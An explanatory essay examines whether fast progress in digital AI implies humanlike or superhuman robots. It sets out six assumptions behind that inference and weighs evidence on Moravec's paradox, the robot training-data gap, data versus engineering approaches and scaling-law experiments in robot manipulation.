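# Will robots catch up with digital AI? The assumptions behind forecasts of humanlike and superhuman robots

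## The argument from digital AI to capable robots, and what it assumes

A robot is a machine that makes physical movements under the control of a program. Most industrial robots today repeat a fixed script. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a task-by-task review of robot capabilities, gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Over the past decade, engineers have begun to replace such scripts with neural networks, which learn a skill from recorded examples or by trial and error. Chatbots and coding systems, which were built with the same general approach, have improved very quickly, so many people expect robots with human or better physical skill to follow soon.

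Digital AI has improved quickly. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best model's score on it rose from 122 in March 2023 to 174 in November 2026, according to Globaia's chart. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for the model. But even the leading models have gaps. Epoch AI tried six of them on real tasks from its own office in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

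### The inference in its strongest form

Robot control once advanced only as fast as engineers could write rules for each movement, a limit that learning removes. Jang (2024), in *robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)*, wrote that at 1X, a maker of humanoid robots, nobody wrote code for any of the skills in the company's demonstration video, and the people who collected the training data also trained the robots. If control is a learning problem, what improved language models (bigger networks, more data, more computation, better training methods) should improve robots too.

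Some people in the industry hold a strong version of this view. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis argues in *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* that modern AI turns most of the obstacles in robotics into data problems, and that robots able to do any task in any domain are inevitable. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared in a January 2026 press release that "the ChatGPT moment for robotics is here" (NVIDIA, 2026). He has a commercial interest in saying so, since Fortune (2026) describes AI for robots and self-driving cars as one of Nvidia's major bets. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, an employee wrote that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too" (quoted in Zvi, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). AI researchers use "the bitter lesson" to mean that general methods that use more computation have tended to beat methods built on human knowledge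 of the problem.

Some evidence supports the analogy. Language researchers found in the last decade that adapting a large pretrained model to a task worked better than training a new model for that task alone. Rivière and Denain see early signs of the same pattern in robots that handle objects. They cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison, which covered 1,800 attempts on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, in which a pretrained model matched or beat single-task models on nearly every task. This result supports broad pretraining but does not show how capable it can make a robot. On the hardest tasks, pretrained models still need extra data for each task and remain too unreliable for wide commercial use.

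A newer version of the inference no longer relies on a robot-specific model. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, describes a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose language or multimodal models of its time) that uses a robot as a tool, much as it already uses a calculator or a web browser. One update in a data center could then improve every connected robot at once, with no new sensors or motors. Isola writes that dedicated systems still perform far better, and that the model's thinking time and the internet connection delay every command. His argument is about how quickly robot intelligence could spread once the models are competent.

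### How a learned policy moves a robot

Roboticists call the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movement a policy. For example, a robot arm bolted to a table might have a two-fingered gripper, one camera above the table and another on its wrist, and be given the typed instruction "pick up the cup". Its policy, here a neural network with no hand-written rules about cups, receives the current camera images, the angle of every joint, the opening of the gripper and the instruction. It outputs a short sequence of movements, such as a list of joint angles that carry the gripper a few centimeters toward the cup while the fingers open. Motor controllers drive the joints to those angles. The policy then receives new images and joint readings and outputs a new sequence. This process gives the arm new targets many times a second until the fingers close and the cup leaves the table.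 If someone slides the cup to the left partway through, the next images show its new position and the arm moves left to follow it.

Force is largely missing from this loop. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, acknowledges that current models basically learn to move between defined poses. A paper cup and a steel cup of the same color need different grips, but a robot may not be able to tell them apart from images until the paper buckles. A two-legged robot also needs a much faster balance controller, which sends commands to the joints hundreds to thousands of times a second, as Michael explains in an essay on how frontier models might come to matter for robotics.

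Engineers produce policies mainly by imitation learning and reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task and training adjusts the network until the robot's movements match theirs. The demonstrations often come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the images and movements. Collecting them is slow. To teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, the startup Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples, or around eight hours of data, according to a survey of the field in the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). Companies also use teleoperation to do the job itself, which makes it hard to tell from their videos what a robot can do on its own. When Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in October 2024, human operators were apparently steering them.

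In reinforcement learning, the network tries out movements, a program scores the results, and training makes the high-scoring movements more likely. Failed trials can break a real robot, so engineers usually run them in a physics simulator and then load the trained network onto the machine. This transfer, known as sim-to-real, has worked well for walking. It works less well where the simulator models friction, soft materials or lighting inaccurately. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* discusses this mismatch as the reality gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports success rates of 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated object-handling tasks, and 12% on real household tasks. These rates come from different tests, so the difference between them is only a rough indication of what simulators miss.

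Google DeepMind introduced vision-language-action models (VLAs) in 2023. Developers start with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text that can answer questions about a picture, and train it further to output robot movements. This pretrained model, called the backbone, mostly helps the VLA interpret words and images. Parada says that a VLA told "I'm thirsty" can generate the steps of finding a drink and picking it up, which a programmer once had to write by hand. The VLA learns to move skillfully from robot data. Rivière and Denain also describe models without a language backbone. Some derive movements from generated video, and others are pretrained on massive simulations or on recordings of robots at work.

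### Legs, hands, machines and the human shape

Robotics includes problems that have advanced at very different rates. Locomotion is moving the robot's own body, by legs or wheels. Manipulation is moving or changing objects by contact, usually with a hand or gripper. Dexterity is the ability to manipulate varied objects precisely, quickly and reliably, using sight and touch to make corrections. Locomotion and manipulation both depend on the robot's hardware, including its motors, joints, sensors and batteries.

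Locomotion has recently improved fastest among robot skills. According to Understanding AI, a robot sprinter needed only 8.86 seconds to cover 100 meters at Beijing's World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026. That beats the human world record easily, and the fastest robot of the year before took more than 20 seconds. Yet Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the newsletter that picking up a Coke can is very difficult. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy to automate, and vice versa. Brian Machado, another robotics executive, gave a physical reason when he said that as a robot dances, "the floor doesn't do anything". A pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water each respond differently to a grip, and the robot's control policy has to adjust for this, so a video of a backflip is poor evidence that the same robot could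 pack a box.

A robot's shape also doesn't determine its skill. A humanoid is a robot with roughly human shape, whatever its skill. A humanlike robot, as the term is used here, has that shape and also human-level physical skill over a wide range of tasks, and no such robot exists yet. A superhuman robot can have any shape, but it beats skilled people in speed, precision, strength or reliability over a wide range of tasks. The Beijing sprinter is a humanoid that beats every person at one task, but its range is too narrow for it to count as humanlike or superhuman. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, a non-humanoid warehouse robot, unloads heavy boxes at speeds that appear faster than a person's.

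### The six assumptions

To get from fast digital progress to humanlike or superhuman robots in everyday work, the inference needs six further claims.

1. Gains in digital AI carry over to robot control. Michael argues that the link is weak at present. Physical Intelligence's π0 used a backbone of only 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Figure's Helix uses one of 7 billion. Once a backbone can identify the objects on a table, a better one adds little, so new frontier models seldom produce better robots. There are signs of a stronger link. Anthropic attributes its models' progress at programming robot dogs to general scaling, and it reports that Fable 5.2 outperformed most purpose-built systems at controlling a simulated two-armed robot. The assumption fails if frontier models go on improving and the robots that depend on them do not.

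2. Developers can get enough physical data, or find a substitute. The text and video behind today's chatbots already existed online, whereas companies have had to pay people to produce data for humanoids, as the roboticist Brooks points out. Ken Goldberg of UC Berkeley speaks of a "100,000-year data gap" in The Robot Report, and Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) makes the speed of future advances depend partly on high-quality training data. Simulation and videos of people are the main candidates to fill the gap, although a video does not record the robot commands that would reproduce the action. If every new object and room goes on requiring costly new recordings, this assumption is false. The cost per object may be small in a narrow job: Galbot, whose robot picks boxes in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, told Understanding AI that each new item takes five minutes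 of training.

3. Precision and reliability keep rising with scale. A user can ask a chatbot to try again, but a dropped glass stays broken. On a set of household challenges, Physical Intelligence's robot succeeded 52% of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of them. Long jobs demand far more. If a robot completes each step 99% of the time, it finishes a 20-step job 82% of the time; at 95% per step the figure is 36%, assuming that failures are independent and the robot never recovers from one. Success rates that level off below what employers need, however much data goes in, would refute the assumption. Parada thinks that even an "internet-sized" amount of data on positions would very likely leave additional work to do, because people also feel forces. Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics textbook, told Quanta that the VLA approach is "doomed to fail",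 while Russ Tedrake of MIT argues for large-scale data collection and large pretrained models.

4. Hands, touch sensors, motors and batteries are good enough, or will improve in time. Tedrake considers present hardware exceptional, on the ground that a robot becomes "incredibly capable" when a person teleoperates it. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* takes the opposite view: even perfect simulations and an optimal learning algorithm would leave today's machines unable to do everything people can. Teleoperation offers a partial test. If skilled operators can do a job through the robot, its body suffices for that job and the policy is what is missing. If they cannot, the fault may lie in the hands, or merely in a control link that gives the operator no sense of touch.

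5. Companies can build, deploy and maintain robots in large numbers. A new language model reaches its users as software, but each robot needs parts, installation and repair. Agility Robotics found that some of its humanoids fell over when they crouched, because a circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until a cable came loose. The purchase price of a robot has historically been well under half the total cost of deploying it, according to Understanding AI. This assumption breaks down if the cost of setup and repair at each site stays high as fleets grow, or if manufacturers cannot expand production.

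6. Human roles need a humanlike robot and not some other machine. Stairs, doors and tools fit human bodies, and one robot that could use them all might do many jobs. Against this, Rivière and Denain judge that the humanoid form is rarely the best suited to industrial work. Wheels cost less than legs and keep a robot upright when the power fails, though they cannot climb stairs. The assumption is wrong wherever specialized machines, or workplaces rearranged to suit them, can do the work more cheaply.

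### Which robots need which assumptions

Useful robots have the fewest requirements. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows warehouse goods at close to human speed, works in a space arranged around it and calls for human help with the rare item it cannot handle. Such a robot needs data, reliability and hardware for one narrow job, and an owner who can afford to install and maintain it, but it doesn't need a human shape.

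For a humanlike robot, the data, reliability and hardware must be good enough for homes and building sites, which nobody can rearrange to suit a machine. Widespread use would also require mass production and a human shape that is worth its extra cost, but a laboratory could build such a robot without either.

Superhuman robots can take any form, but they need greater precision and better hardware than humanlike ones. A policy trained only to match human demonstrations has no obvious way to surpass the demonstrators, so developers would probably need reinforcement learning or some other source of improvement. As with humanlike robots, mass production would be necessary for a large effect on work but not for a single prototype.

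Building these robots does not strictly require carry-over from digital AI. Michael allows that developers might reach human-level skill by scaling up their own robot data, in which case frontier models would hardly matter. But without carry-over, rising scores in mathematics or coding are a poor guide to when capable robots will arrive. Carry-over could also ease the data problem, since accurate simulators, if frontier models can build them, might replace much of the teleoperation. It offers less direct help with hardware failures such as overheating motors or loose cables.

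## Arguments from the human brain and from the amount of training data

Doubts about whether progress in reasoning carries over to movement are older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement was difficult or impossible. Marvin Minsky, another early AI researcher, put it as "easy things are hard", according to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). In a passage reprinted in *On logic and generative AI* (2024), Moravec recalled that in the early 1970s some creators of reasoning programs seemed to blame the poor results in robotics on the abilities of the people who chose to work on it. As demonstrations accumulated, he concluded that robotics itself was harder.

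### Why movement might be the harder problem

Moravec attributed the paradox named after him to evolution. In his view, the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of surviving in the world, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People see and move so expertly that they do not notice how hard it is. Reasoning feels hard only because human brains have had little time to evolve for it.

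Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, considers this explanation incomplete because basic communication is also ancient, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. In his version, a skill should be hard to replicate in machines if it is ancient and if getting better at it helped animals survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but communication mostly fails the second, because being good at it brought little benefit to an animal whose companions were bad at it.

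Erdil thinks intuition misleads people here because they judge a task's difficulty by how much individuals differ at it. One mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another, whereas nearly everyone can pick up a cup, so picking up a cup seems easy. He therefore predicts that, among people with equal training, the further the best outperform the average at a task, the earlier AI should master it.

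He also compares the brain's computation with the computation used to train AI models. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second. If one firing does about as much as one arithmetic operation in an artificial network, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, roughly the speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip. A person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so learning up to that age takes some 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Developers of frontier models now use more than that. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶, which is 50 to 5,000 times the estimate for the brain.

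So a shortage of computation does not explain why such models lack an adult's motor skill. Erdil traces differences in performance to computation, data and algorithms. Frontier models have at least as much computation as a brain and far more data, so he infers that the brain has better algorithms for the tasks that people still do better. Genes cannot supply these skills ready-made because the genome is too small. He puts it at around 400 megabytes, while the brain stores about 100 terabytes at one byte per synapse. Moravec's billion years of stored experience, taken literally, would not fit in the genome. Evolution could pass on a design for the brain, a way of learning and some instincts, but each person has to learn the rest.

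The weak step in this argument is about data. Frontier models have been trained on far more text than any person reads, but on very little data about moving a body, while a child practices all day with constant feedback from muscles and skin. The gap in movement could therefore come from missing data rather than worse algorithms. The conversion from synapses to operations is also rough, but the conclusion about computation still holds because Grok 4 exceeds even the top of the range.

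### Does the paradox predict anything?

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay on the site Normal Tech, rejects the paradox altogether. A proper test would rate a sample of all possible tasks by how hard each is for people and for AI, then look for a negative correlation. According to the essay, nobody has done this. AI researchers seldom discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. They discuss tasks like soccer, which is easy for people and hard for robots, and web search, where the reverse is true. Looking only at such tasks will produce a negative correlation, whether or not one exists across all tasks.

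The essay's best counterexample is computer vision. Sight is ancient and heavily shaped by natural selection, so it was once a standard illustration of Moravec's paradox. Around 2012, researchers began running deep learning on graphics chips, and object recognition rapidly became much better. Most of the scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out. A forecaster who relied on evolutionary age in 2010 would have been badly wrong about vision, and according to the essay, the same could happen with robots.

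The essay also casts doubt on the idea that reasoning is easy for computers. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which could plan how to stack blocks in a world with fixed rules but failed on messier problems. This objection is somewhat weaker now that frontier models solve very hard mathematics, though answers in mathematics are unusually easy to check. The essay suggests that the lack of such easy checks holds AI back in areas like law.

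Moravec's observation still describes what happened in AI research on manipulation, but there is no good evidence that it is a law about all tasks, and vision contradicts it as a guide to timing. Erdil calls his picture speculative and treats variation between people as one signal among many. In December 2024 he expected AI to take over mathematics and software engineering before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Events so far fit that forecast, but both trends were already visible when he made it. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) made the theory more usable by having language models score 19,000 work tasks on four factors, including variation in human performance and the amount of data. Management and science scored as most exposed to automation, and maintenance and construction as least exposed. The scores agree fairly well with an earlier index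 (a correlation of 0.72), but that index also came from ratings of tasks, so the agreement is only weak evidence of what robots can do.

Erdil's account can also explain AI's success at vision, because he expects AI to learn a task sooner when it can train on much more data than a person ever sees, and researchers had huge numbers of images. If that is why AI succeeded, the evolutionary age of an ability matters less for a forecast than how much suitable data robots can get.

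### Why the shortage looks like data and not computation

Epoch AI compared the computation that developers use to train robots with what they use elsewhere. It collected 26 manipulation models with real-world tests, fitted a trend to the 14 largest for their time, and did the same for frontier models. In August 2025 the trend for manipulation stood at about 1% of the trend for frontier models. Individual models differ more widely:

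| Model | Date | Main use | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Language | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| RT-2 (Google DeepMind) | July 2023 | Manipulation | 5.7 × 10²³ |
| Helix (Figure) | February 2025 | Manipulation | 8.8 × 10²² |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | April 2025 | Manipulation | 6.1 × 10²² |
| GR00T N1.5 (Nvidia) | June 2025 | Manipulation | 5.8 × 10²³ |
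| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Language | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

These figures overstate how much the robot models learned from robots. Epoch AI counts the computation used to train every pretrained part, so RT-2's total includes the training of the large vision-language model inside it. In the ten cases where Epoch AI could separate out the robot training, the largest amount was about 10²³ operations, for GR00T N1.5, which Nvidia trained on synthetic and simulated data as well as real recordings.

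The labs behind many of the strongest robot models also build much larger frontier models, so they could afford a hundred times more computation if it would give them a much better robot. Epoch AI infers that they lack the data to use that much computation well, and that hardware may be a further limit. Training for longer on a small set of recordings soon leads a network to memorize them. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports this effect in a robot model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. When the model was trained on 2,500 or 5,000 hours of recordings, its errors on unfamiliar recordings fell and then rose again. With 10,000 or 20,000 hours, the errors kept falling.

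The evidence is still circumstantial, because Epoch AI bases its conclusion about data on public commentary and private correspondence with robotics experts, not on an experiment. The models may also be small because a policy has to produce new movements many times a second and large networks respond slowly. The count predates the tests of late 2026 in which frontier models controlled robot arms directly. Under Epoch AI's rule, such a system would count at full frontier scale. The data include one early precedent, PaLM-SayCan from 2022, which used an unmodified language model to choose among a robot's existing skills and is far above the trend.

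### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known measure of the shortage of robot training data comes from *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*. Goldberg estimates that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings. At that rate of collection, he writes, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

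The conversion divides the number of tokens, the word fragments and image patches that a model processes, by the speed at which a person takes them in. Goldberg credits the method to a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and does not give the rates. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) uses 1.3 tokens per word and 300 words a minute. At those rates, a trillion tokens take about 4,900 years of nonstop reading, so 100,000 years would correspond to roughly 20 trillion tokens of text. Assuming a slower reading speed would make the gap larger for the same data. Goldberg's editorial includes images in the count, but in an interview with The Robot Report he attributed the whole 100,000 years to text.

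An hour is also a poor measure of information. An hour of reading covers 18,000 words that a writer chose. In an hour of robot video, most frames look almost the same as the one before, but each comes with joint positions that no text contains. Counted in hours, Goldberg's language model has had 25,000 times as much data as a four-year-old. The AI researcher Yann LeCun counted data volume instead and reached the opposite result. In a post quoted by Scientific American, he claims that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times more data through the eyes than the biggest language models have trained on.

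Even in Goldberg's own unit, years, the time needed depends on how many robots are recording. At 8,766 hours a year, 100,000 years is about 876 million hours, while a dataset of 100,000 hours is about 11 years. If 10,000 robots each recorded 20 hours a day, they would produce 73 million hours a year and take 12 years to reach 876 million. With 100,000 robots, it would take a little over one year. If people steered the robots, recording 73 million hours a year would require about 36,500 full-time operators and cost about $1.5 billion a year at an assumed wage of $20 an hour.

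A newsletter post, *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, does a similar calculation with a smaller target, the 2 trillion tokens used to train the language model Llama 2. It assumes ten video frames a second and counts only one useful token per frame, because robot frames repeat so much. One robot would then need to work continuously for about 6,300 years. The post raises this to 70,000 years to allow for time when the robot is idle or records nothing useful. A fleet of 1,000 robots would take 70 years. The post then assumes ten years of simulated data and ten years of human video for each year of robot data, divides by ten twice, and arrives at 0.7 years and a cost of around a billion dollars.

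Dividing by ten twice is generous, because simulation and video add to the robot's data rather than multiply each other. Ten years of simulation and ten of video, added to one year from the robot, make 21 years of data, which would cut the 70 years to a little over three. Even that assumes that an hour of simulation is worth as much as an hour on a robot. The post acknowledges that its multipliers could fail if the hard part of robotics is the contact between gripper and object. It also stresses the need for varied data. Thousands of robots doing the same job in similar warehouses would supply enough hours but wouldn't teach a policy much about kitchens.

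### How much experience is enough

Robots may not need as much training data as language models. A four-year-old who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 17,500 hours of experience. A 30-year-old has lived for roughly 263,000 hours, including sleep, and many people of that age can cook, drive and repair a bicycle. Some robot datasets are already that large. According to *The Physical Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a secondary account, the dataset for the robot model GEN-0 contained 270,000 hours of manipulation data by December 2025 and was growing by 10,000 hours a week.

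No robot has the dexterity of a 30-year-old, despite datasets of this size. This makes it less plausible that robots simply lack practice, and gives some support to Erdil's view that brains learn more efficiently. But the hours in these datasets may also be less informative than a person's, because a person feels every grip and chooses what to try next. Brooks, for one, considers touch essential to dexterity. A robot that learned as efficiently as a brain might need far less than 876 million hours, while one that learns as language models do, from recordings that omit touch, might need more. Goldberg expects robots to need more because he considers physical skill more complex than language, but he gives no estimate.

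After broad pretraining, a new task can require very little data. For an earlier model, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), the developers collected 338 hours of teleoperation for taking apart Lego and 400 hours for folding towels. Its successor, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, learned four new tasks, including refilling a printer and loading a washing machine, from an average of less than 10 hours each, and succeeded in 75% of attempts. Physical Intelligence likewise needed under nine hours for most of the household challenges described in the previous section. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, and a robot that fails a quarter of the time is not ready for most jobs. Still, adding one skill to a pretrained robot takes much less data than training a robot to do everything. Experiments that measure how success grows with data, the subject of the next section, are a better guide to the total data needed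 for that than estimates based on a hypothetical person's reading speed.

### Where more robot data could come from

Teleoperation gives the cleanest data, because the recordings come from the robot that will later do the task. But eight hours of work produce at most eight hours of data, as Goldberg told The Robot Report, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* adds that operators tend to repeat a narrow range of tasks in a few places. Datasets have still grown quickly. In 2023 the largest ones in research held a few tens of hours, an organizer of the Open X-Embodiment project said in IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*. His project pooled about 2,000 hours from 21 institutions within months, and Physical Intelligence then collected about 10,000 hours in a year. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, from the same newsletter as the fleet calculation, credits much of this growth to ALOHA, a low-cost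 design for teleoperated arms. A mobile kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about as much as a single research arm used to.

Hand-held grippers let people collect training data for robots without using a robot. A person does ordinary tasks with a device that has two robot-style fingers and a camera, and the device records its own movements. The Xiaomi team gathered more than 100,000 hours of data this way, from over 1,700 settings in homes, shops, factories and outdoors, according to its summary of *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*. People could not have labeled so much footage by hand, so the team had a vision-language model describe what changed in each clip, which took about two weeks. Progress in digital AI thus helped robotics by making the data usable, without the language model having to control a robot.

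To move from the hand-held device to real robots, the team still needed a second dataset of about 10,000 hours, including 7,200 hours recorded on its own robots. Adding 20,000 hours of gripper data raised the robot's success rate on four household tasks in unfamiliar rooms from 26% to 75%. The team lacked the computing budget to run this comparison on the full 100,000 hours, so the value of the other 80,000 is unclear. The grippers also have only two fingers. Brooks describes the two-fingered gripper as still the dominant robot hand, so the data suits most robots, but it includes no examples of using five fingers. Researchers have built versions of the device for hands with several fingers, such as DexUMI and DexWild.

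Video of people is by far the largest source of training data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of it, a third of his target. But a flat image does not show exactly where the fingers are in space, and he does not expect researchers to be able to recover their precise motion in the foreseeable future. Physical Intelligence got around part of this problem by pretraining its VLA on enough varied robot data, after which the model learned from human video. Without such pretraining, the network represented human hands and robot arms as unrelated, but the two representations began to overlap as the robot data grew more diverse. Video could therefore multiply the value of robot data, but a company would still have to collect the robot data first.

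Another option is to put sensors on people. Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, has volunteers cook while sensors record their joints, muscles, gaze and fingertip pressure, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. This captures forces that ordinary video misses, but it costs far more per hour than downloading a video, and the data still come from human hands rather than robot hands.

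Simulation can produce images and motor commands in almost any quantity, but the reality gap is especially wide for manipulation, where the outcome depends on tiny dents in an object and on friction that varies across its surface. Goldberg writes that an error of less than a millimeter can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Simulation seems more useful as a supplement to real data. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* describes an Nvidia experiment in which researchers combined ten real demonstrations of a humanoid's task with 1,000 simulated ones, but it expresses doubt that such a ratio would hold indefinitely.

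### Data first or engineering first

At the field's largest research conference, held in Atlanta in May 2025, six roboticists debated whether data will solve robotics. *Science Robotics* published their arguments that August (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025), in *Data will solve robotics and automation*). Rus and Russ Tedrake, also of MIT, argued in favor of data. Rus said that equations describe a controlled setting well but that their assumptions fail outside it, and that nobody can write down the physics of folding laundry in a useful form. Tedrake cited a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of varying size and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of other tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers had previously had to program.

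Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University defended mathematical models. Kaelbling worried about safety, because a system that nobody understands may suddenly fail. Billard said that language and vision are misleading precedents, because real robot data is scarce and physical tasks vary without limit. Park argued that researchers can use known principles of motion and force to decide which data to collect, so that a network need not rediscover those principles. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech favored combining mathematical models with learning from data. He had seen robots trained only on raw data fail in unusual cases that a physical model would have predicted.

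The two sides disagree less than the title of the debate suggests. According to MIT CSAIL, Tedrake expects that robots will need both data and models and that the work may take decades. He also said that applying pretrained language models directly to robots is not enough, and that robots need sensors for force and touch. The apple slicer shows that recovery can emerge from demonstrations, which partly answers the objection that such robots are brittle. But it doesn't show how often the robot fails, and Kaelbling's objection is about rare failures.

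Goldberg, who moderated, disagrees with the data camp mainly about timing. He accepts that general methods trained on enough data will eventually work best. But he thinks that for the next few years companies should combine learning with conventional engineering, which uses separate modules for perception, motion planning and control that engineers can test and repair individually. Such a robot can become reliable enough to sell before anyone has 100,000 years of data. Once sold, it records data on objects in real workplaces at the customer's expense, and its makers use this data to improve it and teach it related skills. Goldberg calls this a data flywheel.

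Goldberg's examples are the robotaxi company Waymo and Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, so he has a financial interest in the argument. Ambi's machines sort parcels without supervision, though a person helps a few times an hour when they drop one. Goldberg reports that over four years they handled more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data, which the company used to develop a machine that stacks parcels. That is about 193,000 hours, more than Xiaomi gathered with its grippers, but nearly all of it shows parcels moving through similar facilities. Most factory robots produce even less varied data, because they repeat one movement. This kind of data flywheel could close the gap in hours long before it closed the gap in variety. To get from sorting parcels to working in kitchens, a company would need a series of robots that each do a new job well enough to sell before there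 is much data about it, which is why Goldberg puts the engineering first.

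## Experiments on how robot skill grows with data

A data flywheel is worthwhile only if new recordings keep improving the robot, and a company would like to know how much they will help before paying for them. Developers of language models make such predictions with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to the amount of training data, the size of the network or the computation used. They train several small models, fit a formula to the results and use it to estimate how well a much larger model will perform.

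Most scaling laws are power laws, of the form Y = β × X^α, where Y is the error, X is the amount of data, and β and α are constants, with α below zero. Each time the data grows by a given factor, the error shrinks by a constant factor. If α is −0.5, for example, every fourfold increase in data halves the error. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the measurements form a straight line, which is easy to extend. The extension can mislead if the line bends beyond the last measurement, or if Y is only loosely related to what an employer cares about, such as how often the robot drops a glass.

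A robot can improve in breadth, succeeding with new objects and in new places. It can also become more precise and reliable at a task it already knows, such as fitting the same plug into the same socket with less room for error and fewer failures. Experiments suggest that improving precision and reliability can take far more data than improving breadth.

### New objects and new places

The best-known power law for breadth comes from *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). The researchers recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. The tasks included pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. They trained policies on between 1 and 32 pairs, each with one place and one object, then tested them in eight new places with new objects. Testers scored each stage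 of the task. The gap between the average score and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of pairs.

More demonstrations with the same object in the same place soon stopped helping. With 32 pairs of objects and places, performance leveled off at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. The team then used this approach for folding towels and unplugging chargers, and four people collected enough data for both tasks in one afternoon. Across all four tasks, the policies succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts in new places. The policies also depended on an image network pretrained on other pictures. When the team trained that network from scratch, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

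The researchers extended their line to predict that the mouse task would reach a score of 0.99 with 1,191 pairs, but they did not test the prediction. That is 37 times the variety they had collected and, at 50 demonstrations per pair, would require about 60,000 demonstrations of one simple task. They also judged that six measurements per curve were too few to fit a formula with a floor, which is error that remains however much variety is added. If there is a floor above 0.01, more variety would never bring the robot's score to 0.99.

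Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Choose What to Manipulate*, compared several curves for how robot skill grows with the number of kinds of object in the training data. Their robot threw away rubbish or fetched drinks, and a box drawn on the camera image showed it which object to handle. They trained 76 policies on 1 to 16 kinds of object. An exponential curve fitted both tasks best, though the power law was close for fetching drinks. All the curves show diminishing returns over the range tested, but they can give very different predictions for a thousand kinds of object, and measurements at only five sizes, up to 16 kinds, cannot show which prediction is right.

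These experiments trained a separate policy for each task. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead studied a general model, LingBot-VLA, from the robotics developer Robbyant. They pretrained it on amounts of teleoperation data ranging from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, collected from nine types of two-armed robot, then trained it further on demonstrations of each test task. Average success across 25 tasks rose throughout that range, with no sign of leveling off.

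Success was still low at the end of that range. On the full test of 100 tabletop tasks, with 130 demonstrations per task, the best version of LingBot-VLA completed 17% of attempts within the three-minute limit. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 completed 13% and Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 completed 7%. The curve was still rising at 17%, which is evidence that more data helps, but it isn't enough to estimate how many hours a 90% success rate would take, and Wu, Lu and colleagues give no equation for it. For the next version, the developers collected 60,000 hours of data, including 10,000 hours of human video. In *From Foundation to Application* (2026), they argue that practical robots also need a wider range of controllable movements and better prediction of how a scene will change.

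### Scaling laws claimed by a company

The startup Generalist AI writes that its model GEN-0 "showed for the first time that scaling laws exist in robotics", and that performance improved together on all the tasks it tracked without task-specific training. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* gives a formula that uses the number of pretraining recordings to predict the model's error after further training on a set of tasks. The company says it uses such formulas to estimate how much more data a partner's task needs. Radical Ventures, which has invested in the company, reports that the later GEN-1.5 was still improving smoothly after eight months of pretraining.

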